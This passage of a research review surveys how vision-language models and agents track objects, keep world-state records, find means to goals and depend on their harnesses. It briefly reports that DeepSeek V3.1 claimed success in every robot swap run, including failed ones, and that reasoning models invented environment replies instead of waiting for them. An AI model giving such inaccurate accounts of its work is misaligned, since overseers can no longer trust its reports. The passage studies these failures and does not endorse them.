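The proof turns any list of swaps between neighbours into a video. In each swap, one object passes above the other, and neither moves far enough between frames to be mistaken for another object. The result therefore holds even for a solver that detects every movement correctly. The theorem itself is about deciding whether all the objects have returned to their starting order, but a network that could follow any single object could also decide this, with one copy per object and a comparison of the answers.

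The theorem does not by itself explain why models failed with two or three cups. With two cups, the solver only needs to know whether the number of swaps is odd or even. With three, number the positions 0, 1 and 2 from left to right, and let c be the sum of the two positions that change places. A ball at position x then moves to c − x, or to the remainder after dividing by 3 if the result is outside the range. After five swaps its position is

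c₅ − c₄ + c₃ − c₂ + c₁ − (starting position),

again taking the remainder after dividing by 3. Suppose the ball starts on the left and the swaps are left–middle, middle–right, left–right, left–middle and middle–right. The values of c are 1, 3, 2, 1 and 3, so the formula gives 3 − 1 + 2 − 3 + 1 − 0 = 2, and the ball is on the right. A network can add these numbers all at once, without following the ball from place to place. Four objects also allow a shortcut, though a more complicated one, because the permutations of up to four objects form what mathematicians call a solvable group. With five or more they do not.

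The pairing method also needs only three rounds for five swaps, and large models have dozens of layers. The theorem limits what a network can do with arbitrarily long sequences, and 12-second videos are far from that limit.

A network that could represent a shortcut may still fail to learn it. Liu and Lee trained a small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 500 cup videos, giving it only the correct final answers. After 60 passes through the videos, it did no better than chance. As with Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-shaped graphs, learning only part of the solution, such as recognising one of the swaps, barely improves the answer. However, 500 videos are too few to show that direct training would always fail.

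### Writing down the path

Liu and Lee had more success with Molmo2, an open model trained extensively to follow objects through video. It could already write out an object's coordinates every half second when asked to track it. But when asked where the queen of hearts ended up, it answered only "left", "middle" or "right" and did no better than chance.

The researchers fine-tuned it on 300 text-only examples, each with an invented path followed by the answer. The training rewarded the model for the final answer and not for the path. Training took three minutes on one graphics chip and raised accuracy from near chance to 91%. In one card video, the trained model wrote a path that starts at 745 on a horizontal scale from 0 to 1,000 and ends at 247, so the answer is "left".

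The training included no video, so it can't have taught Molmo2 to follow cups. Molmo2 already had that skill, and the training taught it to use the skill before answering. The theory predicts that intermediate steps should help, but the steps also have to be accurate. Gemini 3 Pro wrote out swaps too, but it remained at chance because many of them were wrong. The trained Molmo2 also made occasional mistakes, in which its path suddenly jumped from one cup to another.

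### Perception, memory or reasoning?

Gemini 3 Pro's answers suggest that its reasoning was sound. It might write that the left and middle cups had swapped and correctly infer from this that the ball was now in the middle, when a different pair had moved. One misidentified swap can make every later position wrong. The earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56% on a test that includes similar games but marks each swap with an arrow on the frame, which suggests that it too could follow swaps when they were identified for it.

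In *MET-Bench*, Cohen and Mooney compared text and images more directly, using chess and the shell game. Models were given the same kinds of changes in either words or pictures, and tracked the situation much better from words. Cohen and Mooney attribute the difference to deficits in visual reasoning. The pictures contain no continuous motion, so difficulty with motion can't be the whole explanation.

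Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask About the Right Moment*, gave part of the task to other software. A tracking program numbered each cup and followed it through the video. The vision-language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, had to say which numbered cup the ball was under just after the ball disappeared. The software then described in words where that cup ended up, and the model answered from this description without seeing the video again. The researchers also changed one part of the procedure at a time.

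| How Qwen3-VL-8B answered | Drawn cups | Drawn cards | Real cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the video alone | 28% | 28% | 34% |
| From the video with numbered boxes on the objects | 44% | 40% | 33% |
| By picking a numbered object at the start, then reading its final position | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| In the same way, but with the video shown again | 38% | 72% | 47% |

The model could identify the right cup at the start and draw the right conclusion from the description at the end, but it couldn't follow the cup in between. It may have failed to see the movements or failed to remember them. The experiment can't separate the two because the tracker took over both tasks. A lack of frames was not the cause, since doubling the frame rate and enlarging the frames left the model near chance.

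Numbered boxes helped the larger Qwen3-VL-32B much more. It scored 78% on the drawn cups and 100% on the cards when every frame showed a number beside each object. Much of its trouble must have come from telling identical objects apart.

Perception was the main problem, but the last row of the table shows that some models also reasoned badly from correct information. When Yang and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B the video along with a correct description of where the cup had gone, it often answered wrongly, apparently because it relied more on its own reading of the video than on the description. Another open model, InternVL3.5-8B, answered from text alone, yet it contradicted the description in 17 of the 40 cup videos where the description implied the right answer.

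### The newest models

Two OpenAI models do much better. Yang and colleagues describe their paper as work in progress, but it has the most recent results on this task. The last column covers the 107 questions about real cups that remained after Liu and Lee removed the shortcuts.

| Model | Drawn cups | Drawn cards | Real cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34% | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32% | 38% | 36% |
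| Molmo2, trained to write out paths | 92% | 90% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 96% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 100% | 93% |

GPT-6.1 Sol had no tracking program and no special training from the researchers. Since the videos were public before OpenAI trained the model, Yang and colleagues checked whether it had memorised the answers. It answered correctly for all 56 unpublished card videos, and its score fell by only one percentage point when they mirrored the real clips, swapping left and right. The failures of early 2026 were therefore not a permanent limit on vision-language models. However, every open model in the comparison that answered directly, including some of the largest, still scored near chance.

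OpenAI's models are closed, so outsiders can't tell why GPT-6.1 Sol is more accurate than GPT-5.5. Longer reasoning is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-6.1 Sol used an average of 125 reasoning tokens on each real clip, while GPT-5.5 used 2,740. GPT-6.1 Sol probably perceives the movements better. The results also fit the prediction that training should improve tracking in simulated video before it does so in real rooms. GPT-5.5 nearly solved the drawn games but still got about a third of the real ones wrong, and the accuracy of the Molmo2 model trained to write out paths fell to chance on real clips.

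An external tracking program no longer helps GPT-6.1 Sol follow cups. When Yang and colleagues made the model rely on their program, its score on the real clips fell from 93% to 71%, mostly because the wrong cup was chosen at the start or the program lost track of a cup.

A model that can win a shell game may still have trouble tracking objects in ordinary video. TOC-Bench is a set of questions about real scenes, such as how often an object disappears, how long it stays in view and whether it comes back. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 52.5% correctly, compared with 30% for guessing. Adding a written timeline from the tracking program raised its score to 57.7%.

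### Crossing lines and poured water

A model has to use continuity to tell one object from another when it follows a cup through a swap or one line through a tangle of others. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 picture questions that depend as little as possible on language or knowledge. Its "visual tracking" questions use still pictures of lines, mazes and metro maps, so they don't test memory for moving objects.

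Sixteen adults averaged 94.1% on the full test, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. When Gemini 3 Pro had to match objects to the ends of tangled lines, it was right 13% of the time and often switched to another line at a crossing. It scored 20.5% at counting blocks in a three-dimensional stack, where some blocks are hidden behind others. That was the best score of any model, and the adults made no mistakes on the same task.

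Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from one school, in groups aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model consistently above the three-year-olds, and it scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds, a difference of only four questions. The comparison with adults is more reliable because the adults answered all 388 questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that models turn shapes into verbal descriptions and lose details in the process. Reasoning at length did little to make up for this. The largest Qwen3-VL model scored 22.2% with it and 19.5% without it. These models date from 2025, and GPT-6.1 Sol's success with cups is a reason to expect newer ones to score higher.

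Pouring water into another glass changes its appearance rather than its location. Luo and colleagues tested models on pairs of scenes, with the quantity staying the same in one and changing in the other. Six people averaged 98%. Only three of the 112 models got both scenes right in more than a third of the pairs: Gemini 2.5 Pro, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another 82 did so in fewer than 10% of pairs, below the roughly 11% expected from guessing at random among the three possible answers. A model can do worse than guessing if it repeats one answer for both scenes. Models favoured the answer "the same" so strongly that they gave it in 71% to 86% of cases even when the frames were blank.

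The researchers also examined the internals of one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When it wrongly answered "the same", it was more confident and gave more weight to the first frame and less to later ones than when it correctly identified a change. This would happen if the model built a representation of the scene at the start and didn't update it, but the evidence comes from a single model and the researchers didn't intervene to test the cause.

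Asking models to reason step by step lowered accuracy on questions about number and length and made no difference for volume and size. Even when given written descriptions of the videos, the 12 models that Luo and colleagues tested still tended to say that volume and size had changed when they hadn't. Another language model wrote the descriptions, so they may have stressed the visible change and left out the relevant facts. Turning a video into words helps only if the words record the right facts, as the tracking program's did.

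### Do agents lose track before their plans fail?

In text, models can follow very long series of changes. GPT-5 wrote a valid lift plan of 1,729 steps, which would have been very hard to do without some record of where the lift and its passengers were. It also kept running totals of more than 2,000 numbers, but that is less relevant here because the order of additions doesn't matter. Other models lost track much sooner. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, moved one tile in the 8-puzzle and wrote out a board on which two had moved.

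In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) investigated whether such errors come before or after an agent's failures. They built three simple simulated worlds. In the first, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers. In the second, it finds its way through doors that need keys or switches. In the third, it runs a series of software tools that depend on each other's results.

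At every step, one call to the language model reads a written record of the situation and chooses an action. The simulator carries out the action, and another call updates the record, so the researchers could compare the record with the true state throughout. They counted the record as lost when its average agreement with the true state over the last few steps fell below one half, and they compared when this happened with when the agent first chose an impossible action.

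The analysis covered failed attempts by Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini in which the agent both lost the record and tried an impossible action. The agent lost the record first in 71% to 78% of these attempts, depending on the model and the world. The two events came at the same step in 22% to 26%, and the impossible action came first in at most 3%. The median lead was two steps. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was moving objects, the record was on average 84% correct three steps before the first impossible action, 51% correct one step before it and 39% correct when it happened.

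We would expect this order if agents fail because they lose track of the situation, but it doesn't establish the cause. The part of the agent that chooses actions relies on the written record, so a bad record will naturally lead to impossible actions. The study also provides little evidence about agents that make poor but legal moves. In the 8-puzzle experiment, GPT-5-Thinking got stuck in loops even though a program gave it the correct board on every turn, so an accurate record is not enough for good planning. A stronger test would be to correct the agent's record halfway through an attempt and check whether the agent then succeeds.

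Song and Cai also claim that performance collapses suddenly. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed every object-moving task with five things to keep track of, and none with 20 or more. On closer examination, the drop came at about 14. If bigger worlds also require more updates, a small error rate could produce a steep fall, as in the Tower of Hanoi, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model has run out of room for facts. Song and Cai had also chosen the object-moving world for their main experiment partly because success fell abruptly there in a pilot study.

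The claim that stronger models hold out longer has weak support. GPT-4o mini could track about 19 things before its performance collapsed, compared with about 16 for the larger GPT-4o and about 10 for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. An agent's limit may depend as much on how well its model handles this particular form of record-keeping as on the model's general ability. None of the four models tested was among the strongest of 2026, so the limits of 10 to 19 are little evidence of what the best current agents can manage.

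## Can agents find and use means to an end?

An agent with a perfect record of where it left a key still has to work out that it needs the key. It can go wrong here in at least four ways, and a single success rate doesn't distinguish between them. The table illustrates them with the earlier example of fetching a book from a locked room.

| What the agent has to do | In the example | What failure looks like |
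|---|---|---|
| Notice that it needs a means | Realise that the door won't open without a key | It keeps pushing the door |
| Find a means | Guess that the key is in the kitchen and look there | It searches only the hallway |
| Carry it out | Fetch the key and unlock the door | It picks up the key and wanders off |
| Drop it when it no longer helps | Ignore the key if the door is already open | It fetches the key anyway |

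Language models rarely managed to use a tool in the Animal-AI experiment, but any of the first three failures, or poor steering, could explain that. Newer experiments test some of these steps separately.

### A key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, in mazes drawn with text characters. They showed the model the whole maze on every turn, and it chose one step at a time. They prompted it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

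In the first kind of maze, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs, and about 99% of its moves were the best available. But the model was told in the prompt that keys open doors and that it must fetch the key first. The perfect score therefore shows that the model could use a means it already knew about, but not that it could discover one.

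The researchers then removed the door but left the key in place. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. In a third kind of maze, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model took the path with the key 67% of the time.

An agent may fetch a key because it has reasoned backwards from the goal and found that it must open a door, or because it has learned from games and stories that keys are worth collecting. Mazes with a key but no door separate these explanations, since only the learned association would lead the agent to fetch the key. GPT-OSS-20B left the useless key alone in 83% of runs, so it behaved mostly as if it were reasoning from the goal, but the association seems to have had some influence.

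Arghal and colleagues suspect that the association comes from training text about games. It could also come from the prompt, which devotes several sentences to keys and doors, so a model that finds a key in the maze may treat the key as a hint. Running the same mazes with a prompt that doesn't mention keys would help distinguish between these explanations.

The other figures are weaker evidence. In the maze without a door, only about 3% of moves were wasted, and a random wrong move would often lead towards the key. In the two-path maze, both paths were equally short, so taking the one with the key added no moves. The researchers ran the same maze without a key but don't report how often the model chose that path then, so some of the 67% could reflect a preference for one side of the maze. The model reached the goal slightly less often when the key was there (71.4% against 75.5%), but that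 difference of about four runs in 100 could easily be chance.

The experiment's design is more useful than its percentages, partly because GPT-OSS-20B is far from the strongest model of 2026. The researchers also ran it at its lowest reasoning setting because at higher settings it didn't finish reasoning about large, crowded mazes.

### Using an ability when it is only a means

A model that can do a task well on its own may still do it badly when the task is only a step towards another goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a version of Blocksworld in which blocks have different heights. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading contains a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm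 block, averaging 16 readings reduces the typical error from about 0.8 cm to about 0.2 cm.

Measuring is only a means to building the tower. To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers also gave it a separate task in which estimating one block's height was the whole job. They recorded its errors and then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. This gave a prediction of how tall the model's towers would be if it measured as well as it could. Goal-directedness is then

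GD = (actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result).

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than choosing at random. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the measure works.

| | Random choice | Predicted from its measuring | Actual tower | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15 cm | 17 cm | 16 cm | (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5 |
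| Model B | 15 cm | 16 cm | 16 cm | (16 − 15) / (16 − 15) = 1 |

Models A and B build equally tall towers. Model B is poor at measuring but uses all the ability it has, while model A is good at measuring but uses only part of its ability.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Another task gave the models the block heights and required them to plan and build two towers of similar height despite random disturbances. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high. GPT-4o was excellent at building a tower specified for it, but lost this advantage when it also had to decide what to build.

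In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro identified a way to get better information but didn't use it. It measured each of five blocks once, and three of the readings were above 10 cm, although no block in the experiment was taller than that. It wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then added "for now, I'll proceed" and built a poor pair of towers. A single transcript doesn't show how common this failure is.

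A low score isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to answer briefly and finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early may be trading accuracy for speed. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of the prediction. The researchers also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, so the results cover only models without reasoning training.

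### Discovering a means that nobody has described

In all of these tasks, the prompt specifies the means. In BuilderBench, a set of more than 50 construction tasks from Princeton researchers, the agent often has to discover it. The agent controls a simulated robot arm and receives target positions for the centres of some cubes. It has to work out how to make the structure stand.

*AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, 2026) describes four failures by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had three attempts at each structure and kept a written summary of what it had learned.

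| Structure | What would have worked | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes side by side on top of a third | Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees | Kept trying to balance the upper cubes on the unturned one |
| Four cubes packed into a tilted square | Checking in advance which placements would overlap | Put cubes where others already stood and blamed the angle of the gripper |
| Two cubes, one above the other, in mid-air | Stacking them on the ground, then lifting and holding both together | Looked for an invisible support, then used one cube as a base for the other |
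| A staircase that leans to one side | Using counterweights and temporary supports | Placed the cubes directly and saw them fall |

Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees works because it puts support under the centres of both upper cubes. Each cube is 4 cm wide, and the centres of the upper two have to be 2 cm to either side of the middle. The lower cube's edges are also 2 cm from its middle, so without the turn each upper cube balances on an edge and the slightest push tips it off. Turning the lower cube points its corners towards the two sides, where they reach about 2.8 cm from the middle.

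Turning the cube is an unconventional use of a familiar object, because it doesn't bring the cube closer to its target position and helps only by making room for the other two. Claude Opus 4.6 had the cubes' dimensions and could turn a cube when placing it, but the fixes in its summary were to grip the cubes differently, change the order and hold the last one in place.

Ghugare and colleagues conclude that the agents act greedily, always choosing the action they expect to solve the task at once, and that in most of the hard tasks they show no sign of experimenting. The mid-air example doesn't quite fit this description, because the agent did plan an experiment after its first attempt. It planned to put a cube where the invisible support should hold it up, and it wrote down what to do if the cube stayed there and what to do if it fell. But the cubes had already fallen in the first attempt,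 so the agent was testing an idea that its own evidence had refuted.

The conditions also discouraged play, because the agent had only three time-limited attempts and was told to complete the structure. Any attempt spent experimenting would have left fewer for building. The agent also worked from lists of coordinates, although BuilderBench can supply pictures. Ghugare and colleagues accept that this criticism is partly fair, but reply that the same agents can build many easier structures, some with as many as nine cubes.

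### Searching for what is missing

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests search without the physics. Its agents move around a grid and learn what a square contains only by stepping on it. Some squares contain tasks with meaningless names such as "YK2A", and an agent can complete a task only after completing its prerequisites. When the agent finds a task, it learns the names of the prerequisites but not where they are, so it has to look for them, much as someone might search a house for the key to a locked door.

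The agent needs two skills. It has to explore, which means visiting new squares, and it has to exploit what it knows, for example by going back to the door once it has the key. Park and colleagues count a step as an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful square. When there are several useful squares, an agent could go back and forth between them forever while always getting closer to one, so they also calculate

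S = (E − V + 1) + e + n.

Here V is the number of different squares the agent has visited since it last made progress, and E is the number of different connections it has used between them. The term e counts crossings of the same connection beyond the second, and n counts visits to the same square beyond the second. A step that raises S is an error. If an agent walks around a block of four squares it already knows, then after three steps it has visited four squares and used three connections, so S is 0. The fourth step closes the loop, which raises E to 4 and S to 1.

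Among the 13 models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal every time, which shows that the best models of early 2026 could find and use a chain of means on an unfamiliar map with meaningless names. Differences in exploration errors accounted for about 95% of the variation in success between models, while exploitation errors accounted for less than 1%.

The comparison exaggerates the importance of exploration, because an agent that never finds the prerequisites can't reach the goal and has few opportunities to make exploitation errors. But other results support the idea that weaker models don't search enough. With no advice on strategy, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded in 63% of runs. Its success rate rose to 80% when a single sentence told it to prioritise exploration, and fell to 50% when a sentence told it to prioritise exploitation. When the harness gave the model an organised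 record of the map and tasks, it succeeded in 93% of runs and made fewer errors of both kinds. GPT-4.1 could evidently follow the chain of prerequisites to the goal once it had help with searching and remembering.

Meaningful names can also help an agent search. When Park and colleagues turned the tasks into steps for cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45% on a separate set of maps. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25%, making fewer exploitation errors but exploring worse. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found something similar with earlier models. These were worse than a simple linear regression at choosing the best option from past results, but they helped when there were many options with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest which ones to try. General knowledge can help an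 agent guess where a key might be, though it sometimes makes the agent too sure of its guess.

A good search also has to stop at the right time. *Failing to Explore* (2026) gave models tasks with traps, which are mediocre solutions that are easy to find early on. Allowing the models more actions improved their results only slightly, although better solutions were available. In *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), five models chose which experiments to run in a simulated laboratory. The readings were noisy, so a high value could come from a good candidate or a lucky measurement. Three models used most of their experiments to retest the same candidates, while another relied on single readings. On artificial data, all five ended with a worse candidate than a simple script did. A list of untried candidates made the first three repeat themselves less, and it greatly improved the final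 choice of two models on real protein data. Those models seem to have had trouble coming up with new candidates to try.

Training on tasks may make agents worse at exploring. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) lets agents explore simulated worlds for up to 100 steps without giving them a task. It reports that the small model Qwen3-4B discovered 28.5% of what there was to find, but only 18.8% after reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks. Rewarding a model only for finishing a task does little to encourage exploration. If this also happens in larger models, the training that has improved agents' planning so much may not improve their ability to discover new means as much.

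The strongest agents search well in some familiar settings. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), six agents looked for particular items on websites while the researchers added a growing number of misleading alternatives. The computer-use agents from Anthropic and OpenAI lost about 10% of their original success rate, while the other four lost between 26% and 49%.

### Language models in control of robots

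Swapping two objects is a simple test of means-end reasoning for a robot with one arm. To exchange a mug and a cube, it has to put one of them in a third place, a step that only serves to free the arm and the space. Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) gave this task to four language models in *From Language to Action*, using a simulated household where the robot had already put the objects away in a cupboard. The models received text descriptions and chose actions such as "move to", "grab" and "place".

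| Model | Put objects away | Swapped two objects | Attempts at the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 75.5% | 306 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 80% | 66.2% | 320 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 44.4% | 81 |

The lower scores for the swap suggest that needing a temporary place made the task harder, but there are other possible reasons. Some models did not start because they treated the task as already done, and the researchers counted this as a failure after ten requests. The two open models also ran in compressed versions, which can make them less accurate. Claude's perfect score in 16 attempts doesn't show that it would always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 83% would get the same score about 5% of the time. All the attempts used the same starting positions, so even 300 of them test only one puzzle.

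The models were also bad at judging whether they had succeeded, which matters because an agent that thinks it has reached its goal has no reason to look for another means. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every run, including the quarter of swaps it failed.

In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3 to direct a real robot with an arm on a mobile base. Existing software recognised objects and moved the arm, while o3 decided what to do next. In one trial, the robot had to carry a box with a multimeter inside from table 3 to table 2. Its instructions prohibited putting anything on a table it hadn't looked at, and looking at a table while carrying the box would have tipped out the contents. The robot went to look at table 2 first, then fetched the box. Like the detour to the kitchen for the key, this took it away from the object it needed.

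In a longer trial, the robot had to bring everything to table 2 and used the box to carry several things at once. At the end it went back to check that table 1 was empty, which wasn't necessary. Such a step can be a sensible precaution when the agent doesn't know the current state. The robot's information about table 1 was old, and somebody could have put something there, whereas an agent that picks up a useless key in a fully visible maze can see the whole maze.

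Most of the failures were in carrying out the plan. The robot sometimes put things down without checking for space, or relied on an old view of the table. When a user asked for a tool to drive screws, o3 chose a screwdriver over a power drill, despite a note in its prompt that the screwdriver was harder to grip. The arm's planned path would have hit the table, so the user had to press the emergency stop. Sometimes o3 explained how it would do a task and then did nothing, much like Gemini 1.5 Pro with its measurements. Lima and colleagues added a second model that read the log and sent o3 back to work when this happened.

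These trials show that a 2025 model could put enabling steps in the right order on a real robot, but the researchers didn't report success rates, so we can't tell how reliably it did so. The prompt also supplied a good deal of the reasoning, including what each object was good for, worked examples and a list of past mistakes.

### Where the difficulty lies

Software provides the best evidence against a general weakness in means-end reasoning. METR's results show that agents in 2026 could complete many software tasks that take people hours. Such tasks include many steps that serve only to make a later step possible, like installing a missing library so that a test will run. An agent that couldn't connect means to ends would rarely finish such a task.

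Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks and found every goal on Park and colleagues' hidden maps, but it couldn't work out how to balance two cubes on a third. The number of steps can't explain this failure, because balancing the cubes takes only a few.

A more likely explanation is that software and the hidden maps often contain the information the agent needs. An error message may include the name of the missing library, and the map lists each task's prerequisites, so the agent only has to find them. Nothing in BuilderBench mentions turning a cube. When the cube falls, the agent learns that its method failed but not what to try instead. Models have also had far more practice with software than with stacking blocks, and they can read a program's state as text, so they have less to perceive.

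Misperception may explain some of the failures, even in a text maze. Arghal and colleagues trained a small classifier to reconstruct the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, to estimate what the model took each square to be. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have chosen sensibly based on a mistaken picture of the maze. But the classifier made mistakes too, since most of the moves that were wrong in its reconstruction were right in the real maze.

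Some strong models still explored unfamiliar places poorly in late 2025. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the maze, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Thinking revisited places it had already been and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. Its reasoning was almost entirely about its current position and hardly mentioned earlier moves. These trials were informal, but they are consistent with the finding that a written record helped GPT-4.1 on the hidden maps.

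The evidence so far therefore suggests that agents have more trouble finding means to a goal, especially physical ones, than linking known means to it. It doesn't yet show whether they fail because they don't search or because they understand physical objects poorly. Researchers could use BuilderBench to help tell these apart by giving the agent one hint at a time. They could first ask whether turning the lower cube would give the upper cubes more support. If Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly but still never thought of turning the cube while building, it would have the knowledge but be failing to search for a use for it. If it failed to build the structure even after being told to turn the cube, the problem would be controlling the arm.

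## Does progress in agents come from the model or from its harness?

GPT-4.1 did much better on Park and colleagues' hidden maps when the harness, the software around the model, kept an organised record for it. Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-4.1 in the main comparison came from the model itself. A rising score on an agent benchmark could come from either the model or the harness, and developers often change both at once.

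### What a harness can take over

Suppose an agent has to move a shop's website to a new payment system, which takes 300 changes to the code. A good harness keeps a list of the remaining changes in a file, gives the model one at a time, runs the tests after each, returns any error message, and restores the last working version if the model can't fix the error. Because the harness keeps track of the plan, the model only has to get one small change right fairly often, and make some use of the error message when it doesn't.

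On this view, agents improved mainly because engineers learned to build such programs. For example, FLARE's lookahead raised a small model to the level of a much larger one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on an abstract-puzzle competition, calls the "refinement loop" the defining theme of that year. In such a loop, software tries a solution to one puzzle, gets a signal about how good it was, and revises it repeatedly. Some loops use commercial language models. Others adjust networks of only seven million parameters, which performed competitively without any earlier training, so a loop can sometimes work well even with a very small model.

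### One cycle of LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that language models can plan or check plans by themselves, so they proposed LLM-Modulo, in which the model proposes plans and external checkers accept or reject them. The table shows how LLM-Modulo might handle the three-block puzzle in which C starts on A and the goal is A on B and B on C.

| Cycle | The model proposes | The checker replies |
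|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up A, stack A on B | Rejected: A isn't clear, because C is on it |
| 2 | Unstack C, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B | Rejected: every action is legal, but B isn't on C at the end |
| 3 | Unstack C, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B | Accepted |

In each cycle, the model writes a plan and, if necessary, translates it into the format the checkers read. Each checker accepts the plan or reports what is wrong with it. If any checker rejects the plan, the software adds the reported problems to the next prompt and the model tries again. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applied this design to travel planning, with a separate checker for each constraint on a trip. The loop ran until every checker accepted the plan or the model had made ten attempts.

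The checkers have to be external because, according to *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), a language model that checks plans accepts some bad ones and rejects some good ones. A program that applies the rules of Blocksworld makes neither mistake, so every plan it accepts is valid.

However, this doesn't guarantee that the loop will find a plan. If 10% of a model's proposals were valid and feedback didn't improve later ones, ten attempts would produce at least one valid plan 65% of the time. If only one proposal in 1,000 were valid, that would fall to about 1%. The design also needs rules that a program can apply. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that language models can help experts write these rules, but nobody can write a complete set for some goals, such as a good wedding.

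A looser version leaves it to the model to run the check. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents*, Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues (2025) gave an agent based on OpenAI's o3 a tool that tests a whole Blocksworld plan without moving any blocks. If the plan breaks a rule, the tool identifies the first illegal action and explains the problem in plain English. The prompt tells o3 to verify its plan before carrying it out, but no program enforces this. A less careful model could skip the check, which it could not do in LLM-Modulo.

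### A million steps without an error

The most striking evidence for coordination comes from the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle on which reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at around eight discs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that solved the 20-disc version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

The system gives each call to the model a single step. It asks for the same step several times and accepts an answer once that answer is k votes ahead of any other. It also discards replies that show signs of trouble before counting the votes. Suppose that the model picks the right move with probability p and otherwise always makes the same mistake. The right move then wins the vote with probability

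pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For a model that is right 99% of the time, a small increase in the required lead makes an enormous difference.

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong step | Chance of 1,048,575 correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are independent. Voting corrects occasional mistakes but makes consistent ones more likely. If a position misled the model so that it chose the right move only 40% of the time, requiring a four-vote lead would reduce that to 16%.

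Splitting the task this finely has another drawback. *LEAD* (2026), which tests such methods on the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle with jumping checkers, describes a similar one in which the model receives only the current state and returns one move and the next state. The model never sees its earlier answers, so earlier mistakes can't mislead it the way they misled the models that kept a running total of word values. But it also can't notice that it made a mistake several moves ago. *LEAD* calls this a "no-recovery bottleneck".

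The tower also suits dividing a task into steps and voting on each one unusually well, because a simple rule gives the right move at every point. Dividing a task this way requires knowing roughly what the steps are. In the payment example, working out the 300 changes may be the hardest part, and voting on each change doesn't help with that.

### Several agents or one

A harness can also divide work among several agents with different roles. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that larger teams do steadily better on some tests that need only a single answer, reaching 89% with five agents on short programming problems. Coordination overhead and errors spreading between agents matter more on tasks that require an agent to keep acting and observing. A single agent has the advantage of keeping all its reasoning in one memory.

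Handing over work is risky when each step depends on the previous ones. Suppose four agents take turns on a task, and each of the three handover summaries has a 5% chance of omitting a fact the next agent needs. The team will then fail about 14% of the time even if the agents make no other mistakes. If the four agents search separate archives instead, a poor summary from one doesn't harm the others' work. So dividing the work should help most when the parts are independent, and Blocksworld is a bad candidate because the position of one block determines what an agent can do with the next.

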